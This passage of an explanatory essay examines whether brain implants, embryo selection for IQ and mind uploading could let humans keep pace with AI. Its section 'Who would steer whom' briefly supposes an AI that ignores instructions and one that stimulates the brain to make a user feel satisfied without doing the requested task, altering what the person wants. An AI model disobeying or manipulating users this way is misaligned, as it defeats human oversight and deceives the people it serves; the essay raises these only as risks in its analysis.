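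Jiang (2026) explains in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that the rate measures how quickly a person determines which of a task's possible outcomes will happen. In typing, pressing a different key counts as information because it changes the text, while pressing the same key harder does not.

Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski, who study how the brain controls movement, objected that this leaves out most of what the brain does to control the body. The implant maker Paradromics, a Neuralink competitor with a commercial interest in the answer, makes a similar point. It calculates that sampling a person's movements ten times a second gives about 465 bits per second. A pianist also reads the score, controls the dynamics, listens and works the pedals all at once.

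These figures can both be right because they measure different things. In Jiang's example, a skilled Rubik's cube solver makes a few choices a second about which face to turn, and each turn takes dozens of fine adjustments by the fingers. Zheng and Meister count only the choices, while the higher estimate includes the adjustments. Someone operating a robotic hand might need to send both, but someone giving instructions to an AI needs to send only the choices, because the AI can work out the details.

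Paradromics appears to accept this in another article. It writes that even an implant with complete access to a person's thoughts could send everything the person wants to do over a 1959 telephone modem, at 100 bits per second. If that's right, the implant would use only 0.01% of Musk's megabit channel.

Paradromics reports that its brain–computer interface carried more than 200 bits per second with a delay of 56 milliseconds. In the test, researchers played tones to sheep and identified the tones from the animals' brain activity. This measured the device's capacity, not the speed of intentional communication.

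Jiang separates three quantities that people tend to lump together as bandwidth: how much neural signal a device can record, how many distinct brain states software can recognise in that signal, and how much a person chooses to express and recognises as their own. Improving one helps the next, but with diminishing returns. A better recording makes decoding more accurate, which is a large benefit to a paralysed person, but it can't make the person decide faster what to say. Zheng and Meister joked that typing through a Neuralink with very many channels might carry language about as fast as a phone call.

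Jiang also offers an evolutionary reason to expect a limit. Mammal brains differ several thousandfold in volume, but their rhythms run at similar frequencies. One explanation is that brains have to match the speed of muscles, whose proteins are much the same in all mammals. If so, a stream of intentions running thousands of times faster than the body would have given no evolutionary advantage. This is suggestive at best, and Jiang accepts that nobody has measured whether a faster inner stream of plans or meanings exists.

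Many people feel that they often know what they mean before they find the words. Elon Musk argues that the brain spends much of its effort compressing ideas into a few syllables, which the listener then has to unpack. In his view, a brain–computer interface with enough bandwidth could send the whole idea without compressing it.

But the receiver would need to understand the format. Xie and Alanwar compare a word to an entry number in a codebook, where each person has their own version of the entry. In one experiment they cite, 100 people had between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings for common nouns such as "penguin", and each assumed that others shared theirs. Raw brain patterns lack the shared numbers that let people communicate with words, so a machine would have to learn each person's code. With enough recordings it might do so, but there may be less to send than people imagine.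 Musk noted that compressing ideas forces people to work out what is essential, and he expected higher data rates to make them "far more verbose".

On present evidence, the channel is the main limit for people who can't move or speak, and choosing what to express is probably the main limit for everyone else. Musk's forecast offers a good test. If people with implants learn to express themselves several times faster than the fastest talkers, without losing meaning or relying on software to make up the difference, then the channel was limiting everyone, but so far nobody has come close to doing this.

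### Electrodes, ultrasound and nanoparticles

Of the three main approaches, only electrodes have given people fast control of a computer. They record individual spikes within milliseconds, but only from nearby neurons, and implanting them requires surgery. They can also move or stop working. Musk said on the podcast that 10 to 15% of Arbaugh's electrodes were providing signals, compared with about 400 of the 1,024 in the second patient.

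The ultrasound that Merge Labs plans to use can cover a much larger part of the brain. Ordinary ultrasound detects neural activity indirectly, through changes in blood flow that lag the neurons by a second or more, which is a serious handicap for a device meant to be fast. The company intends its proteins to let ultrasound detect the activity more directly. Its co-founder Shapiro has worked for years on one candidate, tiny gas-filled protein shells that reflect sound. Neurons would need new genes to make such proteins, so the device might still require gene therapy even though it avoids putting wires in the brain.

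Ultrasound without the proteins has worked in a person. In 2024 Claire Rabut and colleagues, including Shapiro and his future co-founder Norman, imaged a man's brain activity through a section of artificial skull that lets sound pass. They could tell from the images when he was doing a task, but that is a long way from decoding a sentence. Researchers have so far studied the protein reporters mainly in cells and laboratory animals.

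The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who has predicted a merger of humans and machines for decades, has joined a venture that hopes to use nanoparticles instead of a conventional implant. The particles would be small enough to sit among neurons and would pass signals to and from equipment outside the head. Researchers have used magnetic particles to stimulate the brains of mice, but the approach has not produced a result in people comparable to moving a cursor.

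Both newer methods might eventually reach many more neurons than electrodes do. That would increase the amount of signal recorded, the first of Jiang's three quantities, but would not settle how much more people would have to say.

### Writing to the brain

Stronger forms of merger also require writing to the brain, and some devices already do this. Jiang cites trials in which electrical stimulation of the cortex gave people a sense of touch from a robotic arm, which improved their control of it. Other devices stimulate the brain when they detect the start of an epileptic seizure, and some adjust their pulses to the state of a patient with Parkinson's disease.

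Neuralink's planned Blindsight device would stimulate the visual cortex to let blind people see. Musk expects the picture to be crude at first. He hopes that varying the electric field between 10,000 electrodes could eventually produce the equivalent of a million pixels or more, and finally sharper vision than the human eye provides. Current devices only deliver sensations or regulate brain rhythms.

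Skills look especially hard to write into a brain. Jiang considers copying a pianist's ability into someone else's brain. The pattern would have to fit the recipient's hands, muscles, hearing and habits of correcting mistakes, all of which differ from the pianist's. Learning to ride a bicycle likewise tunes a rider's body to a particular bicycle through repeated errors. Stimulation may speed up this kind of learning, but that's very different from downloading the finished skill. Jiang leaves open whether facts and abstract ideas would be easier.

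The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubted in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that healthy people would gain much from a brain–computer interface. He argued that they already have a fast input channel, because the eye sends the brain around ten million bits per second and a large area of cortex is specialised for interpreting them. The slow part is understanding. Figures in Xie and Alanwar's review support him, showing that people read at only 28 to 45 bits per second. An implant that sent text straight to the visual cortex would still be limited by how fast people can understand it.

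Bostrom raised two further doubts. A healthy person can get most of the benefits from a computer outside the body, without the danger of surgery. And brains have no standard format for storing ideas, so one person's thoughts can't simply be loaded into another's head. Since 2014, decoding software has become quite good at learning an individual's patterns for movement and speech. This somewhat weakens the second doubt in those areas, but that doubt still holds for abstract ideas.

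### Who would steer whom

Even if engineers solve all of these problems and build a very fast two-way link, the last step in Musk's argument, from a wide channel to an AI that serves human will, doesn't follow. An obedient AI would follow instructions typed on a keyboard, and a faster link wouldn't stop a disobedient one from ignoring them. Bandwidth affects how much people can tell a machine, but whether the machine acts on it depends on how its makers built it and who can switch it off.

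A prototype from October 2026 shows how little bandwidth it takes to give an AI orders. NTN24's *Neuralink de Elon Musk lanza novedoso chip que permite la comunicación* (2026) reports that a participant in Neuralink's speech trial can think "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task to activate an agent based on Grok, an AI model from one of Elon Musk's companies. The agent then carries out the task on the computer. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) notes that Neuralink tested the prototype with one person and has not published its speed, accuracy or reliability.

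The prototype reduces the need for bandwidth between brain and computer, though NTN24 presents it as an example of increasing that bandwidth. A ten-word request carries perhaps 50 or 60 bits and could start an hour of work by an agent. Being able to make such a request is remarkable for a man who has lost his speech. But anyone who can talk can already make it aloud, so the demonstration gives a healthy person no reason to want the implant.

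Checking what an agent did is harder than giving it commands. A veto takes only one bit, but a person has to understand the agent's actions to know which ones to veto. Xie and Alanwar put the reading speed for non-fiction at 238 words a minute. If a team of AI agents produced a million words of plans and records in a day, one person would need 70 hours to read them. A faster way of sending commands would not reduce that time. The person could ask another AI for a summary, but would then be relying on that AI.

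Faster output also tends to come partly from software guessing what the user intends. Neuralink already enlarges small buttons when the cursor seems to be heading for them, and a newer "teleporting" cursor predicts the target and jumps to it. This is harmless with buttons because the user can see at once whether the guess was right. If the same approach were extended to sentences or decisions, the AI might supply more and more of the content while the user merely accepted it. The measured rate would then rise even though less of the output came from the user.

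A good enough implant could pick up half-formed words, suppressed reactions and actions the user decides against. Jiang therefore argues that only what the user selects and recognises as their own should count as expression. Requiring this confirmation protects the user, but it brings back the slow step that the implant was supposed to remove.

Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, turns a similar idea into a mathematical model. The model gives the natural brain a processing capacity Φ_H, while the capacity of AI grows exponentially. An implant can add as much machine processing as engineers like. Kitamura assumes, however, that the steps that make consent genuine must happen in the user's own brain, and that the brain can't exchange more information with the machine than it can process. In symbols,

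consent capacity = g(Φ_H, I_flow), with I_flow ≤ Φ_H

where I_flow is the information passing between brain and machine, and *g* increases with both quantities. Since Φ_H is fixed, consent capacity can never exceed g(Φ_H, Φ_H), however powerful the machine is. AI eventually overtakes any fixed limit, so implants alone fall behind.

Kitamura proposes to get around this by enlarging the brain with organoids, small pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells. In the model, organoids count as part of the user's brain, so they raise the limit on consent. Kitamura also assumes that larger organoids pose a greater risk to the person's identity, and so favours combining some organoid tissue with an implant.

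These conclusions follow from the model's assumptions rather than from data. The model counts living tissue, but not silicon, as "the user's brain", and gives no reason why new neurons should represent someone when a chip can't. It also assumes that organoids can grow without limit, while researchers are still at an early stage of connecting them to anything. The result about implants is more useful because it means that a person with an implant could take part in more and more decisions without personally making any more of them.

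With a two-way link, the AI may also change what the person wants, a danger the model leaves out. Musk's picture of the brain illustrates this, perhaps better than he intended. The cortex serves the limbic system, but it can also satisfy drives without doing what those drives evolved for. Musk's example was sex, which he said is now mostly recreational. Similarly, an AI whose goal was to make the limbic system happy, and which could stimulate the brain directly, could produce the feeling of satisfaction without doing anything the person had asked for, and the person might still report being delighted.

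Advertising and social media already influence what people want, but people can look away from a screen or compare what they see with what a friend tells them. A signal sent directly into the brain might be hard to recognise as coming from outside. An implant that only reads brain activity avoids this danger, but the AI's output would still reach the user through the eyes and ears, at the speed of ordinary reading and listening.

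## Genetic enhancement of intelligence

Genetic enhancement aims to raise the intelligence people are born with, including their ability to understand what a machine has done and decide what it should do next. A brain–computer interface can speed up communication between person and machine, but the person still has to do the understanding and deciding. Genetically enhanced people would be biologically human, although some might question that if the editing were extensive.

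Unlike implants and uploading, genetic enhancement works through births, so it suits pronatalists better. But the form that companies sell today does not make anyone smarter, because parents choose among embryos and have a different child from the one they would otherwise have had.

When Kian Sadeghi, the founder of the embryo-scoring company Nucleus Genomics, launched a new model in September 2026, he wrote, "AI is rapidly getting smarter. Now, humanity can too" (Freedom Bunker, *AI Designer Babies?*, 2026). Whether humanity can keep up with AI this way depends on how many IQ points the method adds.

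### How embryo selection works

Embryo selection adds some steps to in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise eggs outside the body:

1. Doctors collect eggs and fertilise them. A typical cycle yields about five viable embryos.
2. A laboratory takes a few cells from each embryo and reads its DNA.
3. Software gives each embryo a polygenic score. It checks a great many places where people's DNA differs and adds up the versions that go with higher test results, giving more weight to those with stronger associations. The weights come from studies of hundreds of thousands of people.
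4. Doctors transfer the highest-scoring embryo to the womb.

The expected gain is the difference between the predicted IQ of the chosen embryo and the average for all the couple's embryos:

expected gain = E(n) × 15 × √(R²/2)

The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average of 100. R² is the share of the variation in IQ across the population that the polygenic score explains. The formula halves it because the genetic variance among siblings is half that of the population. E(n) is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution, or how many standard deviations above average the best of *n* embryos will typically be. It is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten.

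If a polygenic score explains 10% of the variation in IQ (R² = 0.10), about half of that, 0.05, is variation among siblings. The square root of 0.05 is about 0.224, and multiplying it by 15, the standard deviation of IQ, gives a standard deviation of 3.35 points for predicted IQ among a couple's embryos. The highest-scoring of ten embryos is expected to be 1.54 standard deviations above their average, a gain of about 5 points.

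Each additional embryo adds less to the expected gain than the one before. A hundred embryos would raise the gain in this example to only about 8.4 points, since E(100) is 2.51. Better scores help more, but a score has to explain four times as much of the variation to double the gain.

### What shrinks the gain

The example rests on several optimistic assumptions. A score that predicts well across a population may predict less well within a family. As Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* explains, people who are genetically alike also tend to live in similar places and share social circumstances, so part of what looks like a genetic effect can come from their surroundings. Siblings share those surroundings, so that part of the score doesn't help in choosing between them. If it made up half of the 10%, the gain from ten embryos would fall from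 5.2 points to 3.7.

Ten embryos is also optimistic. The number falls with the mother's age, and some embryos that look viable never lead to a birth. With two embryos, the gain in the example is about 1.9 points.

Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper* lists further problems. Scores for IQ are considerably less accurate in people without European ancestry. People tend to have children with partners who resemble them, which can leave less variation among the embryos. Parents may also care about more than intelligence, and the embryo with the best score for IQ may have a worse score for heart disease. MeteoWeb's *Selezione genetica degli embrioni per quoziente intellettivo* (2026) reports that Nucleus's new package includes 35 predictive models, covering traits from schizophrenia to baldness. Each extra trait parents consider reduces the gain in IQ. Selecting for IQ alone may raise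 the risk of autism and anorexia, because that risk is correlated with a genetic tendency towards higher IQ.

### From 2.5 points to 7

In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) made an early estimate of the potential effects of selecting embryos for intelligence. They expected selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the following fifty years.

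Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, simulated embryo selection for IQ using DNA data from 919 young Greek men. They paired the men at random as if they were couples and simulated the embryos each pair might have produced. The best genetic score for IQ at the time explained only 4.3% of the variation in this group. Selecting the embryo with the highest score gave an average gain of about 3 IQ points with ten embryos and 2.5 with five.

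The average gain is a poor guide to any one child's IQ. Karavani and colleagues also considered a favourable case, in which average parents choose from ten embryos using a better score that explains 15% of the variation in IQ. The chosen child would have a 95% chance of an IQ between 88 and 125, and about a one-in-four chance of an IQ below the population average.

Nucleus now claims a much larger gain. According to Freedom Bunker, the company's white paper puts the expected gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos at 14.3 IQ points. Sadeghi advertised this as optimising an embryo's DNA "for 14 IQ points", but parents who don't select get an average embryo, not the worst one. The company itself says the gain over an average embryo is half the gap, about 7 points with ten embryos and 5 with five.

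These figures depend on the claim that the score explains about 19% of the variation in ability between siblings. Nucleus checked this on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry in the UK Biobank, a large medical database. Siblings are a suitable group because they differ in the way embryos do. However, the company ran the check itself and adjusted the result upwards. The Biobank's test of verbal and numerical reasoning is noisy, so Nucleus estimated how well its score would predict the underlying ability. This correction is reasonable because parents care about ability, not one day's test result, but it assumes that a noise-free version of the reasoning test would measure what people mean by intelligence.

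The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, written before the new model, uses a study of siblings to argue that even the best possible score of this type would explain only 14% of the variation within families. Selecting from ten embryos would then gain about 6 IQ points, which the newsletter compares with the average difference of 8 points between two tests of the same person a month apart. Nucleus's 19% is above that proposed maximum, but the correction for noise may explain the gap. If only 60% of the variation in test results reflected real differences in ability, 14% of the variation in results would correspond to about 23% of the variation in ability.

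In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, the US advertising industry's watchdog, recommended that Nucleus stop implying that it can accurately tell which embryo will be the smartest. Nucleus said it would appeal. In December 2025 two committees of the American Society for Reproductive Medicine had called this kind of screening "a nascent and unproven technology" that doctors should not yet use on patients.

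The watchdog's objection is compatible with a 7-point gain, because selection can raise the average while usually missing the embryo that would have turned out best. Karavani and colleagues found this with height, which their genetic score predicted much better than intelligence, explaining about 24% of the variation. In 28 families with around ten adult children each, the child with the top score was the tallest in only a quarter of the families.

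The formula reproduces all the published averages to within half a point, so the estimates differ almost entirely because of R². The table also includes two upper limits. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis based on the science of 2016–2017, calculates the most that a score built from common genetic variants could achieve. The last row uses the claim on Nucleus's subway posters that "IQ is 50% genetic" and shows the result for a hypothetical score that captures all of that 50%.

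| Basis | R² | Gain from 5 embryos | Gain from 10 embryos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karavani and colleagues | 0.043 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| Worked example | 0.10 | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| The Infinitesimal's maximum | 0.14 | 4.6 | 6.1 |
| Nucleus's claim | 0.19 | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Common variants, *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* | 0.33 | 7.1 | 9.4 |
| Perfect score, if IQ is 50% genetic | 0.50 | 8.7 | 11.5 |

Even the gain in the last row is less than one standard deviation. Nobody has yet confirmed any of these gains in children chosen this way, because the children are too young. City News Service's *Super babies?* reports that the oldest are a little over five and that there were an estimated several hundred worldwide in 2025. It also cites a Washington Post report that Elon Musk has at least one child conceived with embryo screening.

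### Iterated selection and editing

A single round of selection can only choose among combinations of two people's DNA. Iterated embryo selection would overcome this limit by breeding from the embryos. Scientists would pick the highest-scoring embryos, derive stem cells from them, turn the stem cells into eggs and sperm, and combine these to make new embryos. They would then repeat the process, and a woman would carry only an embryo from the final round. This could fit several generations of selection into a few years and accumulate favourable variants from many people.

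*Iterated embryo selection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that the technique could in theory raise heritable traits by several standard deviations. For IQ, a gain of four standard deviations would be 60 points, putting the average child at 160.

The main technical obstacle is making the eggs and sperm. Scientists have produced working eggs from stem cells in mice, but research on lab-grown human eggs is still at an early stage. One company working on them, Conception, has backing from Sam Altman and hopes to start from ordinary blood cells. Success would also help ordinary embryo selection by removing the shortage of embryos, though the gain would still level off as the number of embryos grew.

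The other obstacle is that the score may not stay accurate under repeated selection, which would produce combinations of variants that no living person has. Researchers have tested their scores only on living people. A small error in the weights matters little when choosing among five siblings, but it would accumulate over ten rounds of selection. The models already seem to be missing something. The Infinitesimal describes an analysis of UK Biobank data in which the effects of variants in the child correlated negatively (−0.59) with the associations of the same variants in the parents. Nobody has a good explanation, but the newsletter suggests hidden confounding, which could distort the scores over several generations.

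Editing would change an embryo's DNA directly, so it could add variants that neither parent carries. But so many variants affect intelligence that a large gain would take many edits. As a rough illustration, suppose 10,000 variants with equal effects together account for half of the variation in IQ, and that each comes in two equally common versions. Changing one copy of one variant would then raise IQ by 0.15 points, and a gain of 15 points would take a hundred correct edits. The actual effects are unequal, so editors would start with the largest, but they would first have to work out which variants cause the difference and which only sit near the cause on the chromosome.

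In the same illustrative model, an average person has 10,000 unfavourable copies, and changing them all would add 1,500 IQ points, which shows why some people expect so much from editing. But no one knows what such a score would mean. Adding up the effects works for differences among people alive today, but it has to fail at some point, and no one knows how far beyond the present human range that point lies.

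Editing has already produced live births. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins after editing a single gene to try to make them resistant to HIV. No one has shown that editing can raise a person's intelligence. Herasight is another company that screens embryos for IQ, according to *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (Stein, 2026). SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* reports that Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight thinks making many edits at once "may be quite a few years away".

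### Smarter people to make AI safe

Some supporters of genetic enhancement want to produce people clever enough to make AI safe, though they have no hope of keeping up with it. The mathematician Tsvi Benson-Tilsen spent seven years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to stop advanced AI from destroying humanity. Mother Jones (2026) reports that he came to believe neither he nor anyone else was smart enough to solve the problem. He then co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project to work on engineering the human genome.

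The idea predates the current companies. Carl Shulman first described iterated selection in 2009, and MIRI's *New Paper* (2013) presented it as strategically important for developing AI that is friendly to humans. In *New cause area*, Benson-Tilsen, posting as TsviBT (2026), argues for what he calls reprogenetics, biotechnology that lets parents make genomic choices for their future children. He thinks it is morally good and probably feasible, and that more money and effort could speed it up.

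While keeping pace with AI would require large numbers of people to match systems that keep improving, making AI safe might only require a few people to solve a problem once, after which everyone could use the solution. Success could let humans keep control, or ensure that the machines value them regardless of what they can do, but it wouldn't make them as capable as AI or give them work to do.

An obvious objection is that clever people also build dangerous AI. Benson-Tilsen considers it in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025; HIA stands for human intelligence amplification) and argues that enhancement helps on balance. The answer probably depends on whether AI development or AI safety is shorter of talent. If AI companies can make progress mainly by buying more computers, while safety research depends on a rare insight, extra ability would help safety more. If both need the same insights, enhancement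 would speed up both, and enhanced people could choose to work for AI companies, which might well pay better.

The small size of the gains is a more serious problem for both aims. A gain of 7 IQ points leaves almost every selected child within the range of people alive today, while superhuman AI by definition outperforms the best of them. Iterated selection might take some children beyond that range, but a child's genome is fixed before birth, while developers can keep upgrading an AI.

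A 7-point gain would do little for safety research either. On a bell curve, about one person in 32,000 has an IQ above 160. If the whole world fitted that curve, there would already be about 250,000 such people. A million children selected for a 7-point gain would include at most about 200 people above 160, instead of about 30. Persuading a few hundred people who are already above 160 to work on AI safety would have a similar effect without any genetics. If Benson-Tilsen is right that nobody alive is smart enough, producing more people at the top of the present range won't solve the problem.

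His case therefore depends on iterated selection or large-scale editing. A 60-point gain would put the average enhanced child among today's few hundred thousand most able people, and the best of these children might do things that nobody can do now. That is a coherent reason to fund research on these methods, but it doesn't support the claim that today's embryo tests help humanity keep up with AI. His case also depends on there being enough time for the children to grow up, and Benson-Tilsen wants AGI development stopped in the meantime, according to Doom Debates' *Former MIRI Researcher Solving AI Alignment by Engineering Smarter Human Babies* (2025).

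## Uploading minds to computers

Implants and genetic enhancement leave people thinking with a biological brain. An upload would not have that limit, because its mind would be software. Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up, wants to create "Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence", according to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a critique of the company's best-known claim. The most advanced work so far involves flies.

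### From brain to program

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, describe a method with three stages:

1. Scan the brain. Technicians fix the tissue with chemicals, cut it into very thin slices and image them, usually with an electron microscope. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres wide, so the images need to show details of about 5 nanometres. This stage destroys the brain.
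2. Turn the images into a model. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, finds the synapses where neurons pass signals to one another, and estimates from each cell's type and shape how it behaves.
3. Run the model. A computer works out what every neuron does from one moment to the next. The model also needs a body and surroundings, real or simulated, because otherwise it has nothing to sense or move.

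In a common simple model, known as leaky integrate-and-fire, each neuron has a voltage V that obeys

τ × dV/dt = (V_rest − V) + input

Without input, a neuron's voltage leaks back to its resting level, V_rest, and τ determines how quickly. If input pushes the voltage past a threshold, the neuron fires, its voltage resets, and it sends input to every neuron it connects to. That input is stronger if the two neurons share more synapses, and negative if the first neuron is inhibitory.

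Sandberg and Bostrom argue that emulating a brain mainly requires a complete list of its parts and the rules by which they affect one another. Researchers don't have to know how intelligence arises from those parts, but they do have to understand enough to know which details matter.

They also distinguish emulation from simulation. If *x* is the state of a brain and *I* is its input, then

next state = f(I, x) and behaviour = g(x)

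A simulation of a brain only has to match its behaviour, while an emulation also has to match the internal process that produces it. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make something up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

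Brains are noisy, so an emulation only has to stay within the range of things the original might have done, rather than match it exactly.

Brain emulation assumes that modellers can ignore everything below some level of detail. Physicists can simulate a laser accurately without following each atom, but they can't do the same with a turbulent fluid, where tiny movements affect large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible if brains behave like turbulent fluids at every scale. In an informal poll at their 2007 workshop, most participants put the necessary detail somewhere between the firing of individual neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside them. These were expert guesses, and Zanichelli and colleagues still list the question as unresolved.

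### What a wiring diagram leaves out

A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and through how many synapses. Electron microscopes show little of the chemistry that determines how strong a synapse is or how easily a neuron fires. A connectome also omits the hormones and other chemicals that change how whole circuits behave. It records a single moment, so it doesn't show how connections change as an animal learns.

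In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) tested how much these gaps matter. They built a model from the wiring of one female fly, using the simple neuron equation above and unadjusted settings from an earlier model. Then they stimulated pathways with known functions.

Some of the model's failures were informative. The neuron that triggers a fly's emergency take-off fired when it should, but the motor neuron it controls did not respond. Electrical junctions join the two cells in a living fly, but the connectome doesn't include these junctions. When the researchers added the connection by hand, the motor neuron fired. In the model, an odour also activated 68% of the cells in a region that flies use to learn about smells, compared with 5 to 10% in a real fly, and the activity continued after the odour had gone.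 To fix this, the researchers had to reduce one class of synapse to 15% of its original strength. Software had also misidentified the chemical that one pair of neurons releases, so in the model these cells excited neighbours that they inhibit in a living fly.

Minnick and colleagues could spot these errors because biologists have studied individual types of fly neuron for decades. Anyone building a human upload would have far fewer known answers to check against. Researchers mapped all of the roughly 300 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, but even that complete map doesn't correctly predict how signals travel in the living worm.

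Some people think rough models of the brain could be good enough. A commenter on *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* pointed out that artificial neural networks keep working after engineers delete connections or add noise, and that brains evolved in noisier conditions than those computers run in. Another replied that random errors tend to cancel out, while a systematic one, such as a missing chemical signal, affects the whole brain in the same direction. This commenter gave the example of LSD, which dramatically changes a person's mental state even in minute amounts.

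### Flies, mice and people

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as a fruit fly's.

| Brain | Neurons | Largest maps showing individual synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Whole brain (2024); brain and nerve cord of a female and of a male (2026) |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex, 0.2% of the brain |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre of cortex, less than a millionth of the brain |

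The mouse sample contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, but people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. In the human sample, they have fully checked 104 of about 16,000 cells.

Checking takes an enormous amount of work. MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) puts the labour behind the 166,700-neuron male fly map at 44 years, even though AI did much of the tracing. At the same rate, a human brain would take about 23 million years.

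The cost per neuron is falling quickly, though. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm map cost $16,500 per neuron in today's money, while recent work on zebrafish larvae costs about $100. For the whole mouse brain, a 2023 report from the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, estimated that human checking alone would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* now describes a path to a complete mouse map for $100 million in about five years. This path relies on a gel that swells brain tissue to twenty times its size, proteins that make each neuron glow in its own colour, and better tracing software. Nobody has yet combined these methods on a whole mouse brain.

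A human brain would produce 2,000 to 2,800 times as much image data as a mouse brain. If costs rose in proportion, mapping one human brain would cost $200 billion to $280 billion, even using the optimistic cost estimate for a mouse brain.

Recording what neurons do is harder than mapping them, because it requires a living brain. No one has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once while capturing each time they fire. In mice, researchers can follow about a million neurons, or roughly 1% of the brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to prevent recordings of whole mammal brains for the foreseeable future. They propose learning how structure determines function in small animals, such as fish and flies, then applying those rules to maps of larger brains. A human upload would therefore depend on rules that nobody has found yet, and on those rules also holding for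 people.

### Has anyone uploaded a fly?

In March 2026, Eon released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean itself and ate. The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote, "We've uploaded a fruit fly". Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026) reports that he also called it "a real uploaded animal".

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) is more modest. The company connected an existing model of the fly brain, with about 140,000 simplified neurons, to an existing model of the body. Every 15 milliseconds, the program sent the brain model signals for sensations such as the taste of sugar and read the activity of a few neurons that normally carry commands to the body. Eon's staff set by hand how those neurons affected speed and turning. Separate controllers trained to imitate real flies then moved the legs. The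 model had no hunger and could barely learn, and the visual activity it displayed had little effect on its behavior.

*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that most of the simulated fly's behavior came from the body model. The model could already walk and groom, so a short script with rules such as "if there is dust, groom" could have produced much the same video. Eon also left out the nerve cord, where about 15,000 neurons turn commands into leg movements.

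Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, made a similar point with an experiment. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that her team connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body and trained the link between them until the fly walked. A worm has no legs, so convincing movement can't be evidence that a model has captured the right brain. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering and a co-author of the 2025 state-of-the-field report, accepted that Eon's virtual fly is "not a full blown copy" and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model.

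The study by Minnick and colleagues came out seven months later and included the comparison that Eon's demonstration lacked. Their model has 172,433 neurons, including those in the nerve cord, and they did not train it. They put 20 simulated flies through nine arenas containing 32 sources of odour behind walls. With the real wiring, the flies reached 95% of the sources. When they shuffled the connections but kept the number of connections for each neuron the same, the flies reached 18%. Flies that wandered at random reached about 7%. This is good evidence that the wiring contains much of what a fly needs to follow a smell.

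The virtual fly is still some way from an uploaded fly. A fixed rule converted the activity of its motor neurons into steps, and only seven of the fifteen pathways tested met the researchers' criteria for matching the animal. Stimulating a steering neuron on one side made the virtual fly turn the wrong way. The tests also covered abilities that all flies share, whereas an upload of a person would need that person's own memories and character. Sandberg and Bostrom treat reproducing these as a separate, higher level of success.

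### Preserving a brain

Some people hope to have their brains preserved now and uploaded later. Nectome, an American start-up, was taking refundable $10,000 deposits for this in 2018, and Altman was one of 25 people on its waiting list, according to MIT Technology Review's *A startup is pitching a mind-uploading service that is "100 percent fatal"*. The procedure, which is fatal to a living person, floods the brain with fixing chemicals and then cools it. The magazine noted there was no evidence that anyone could find memories in dead tissue. The MIT Media Lab ended a research contract with Nectome after the article appeared, according to Fortune's *MIT ends contract with Nectome, the 100% fatal brain freeze startup* (2018).

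Preservation itself has a better record. The team behind the technique showed in 2015 that it could keep the fine structure of rabbit and pig brains intact, and it won a prize in 2018 for preserving the brain of a large mammal, according to Ámbito's *¿Es posible transferir la mente humana a una computadora para siempre?*. Nectome now claims in its essay *Less Dead* that it can preserve every synapse in a human body, in enough detail to keep long-term memories. That claim relies on current theories of how brains store memories, because nobody has read a memory back out of a preserved brain.

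Preservation at best supplies material for the first stage of emulation. It doesn't keep a person relevant in the meantime. Someone in storage can't work, vote or look after their property, and would have to hope that whoever ran the world later, human or machine, cared enough to bring them back.

### Speed, copies and edits

If the engineering works, an upload would have several advantages over someone with an implant, whether or not it is the same person as the original. Its speed would depend on hardware, so the human mind would no longer be the slow part of a system that combines it with AI. At 1,000 times human speed, an upload could do a year's thinking in under nine hours. No implant can resolve Musk's complaint that talking to people is like talking to trees, but an upload that fast would.

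Copying might matter even more. A surgeon takes decades to raise and train, but once a trained surgeon has been uploaded, making a second would take only as long as copying a file. Copies could work on different parts of a problem at the same time, and a backup could replace a copy that was lost.

Engineers could probably run uploaded minds before they knew how to improve them, because emulation requires little understanding of how a brain produces thought. They could try random changes on a copy and keep those that raised its test scores, but this amounts to experimenting on people, and most such changes would presumably do harm.

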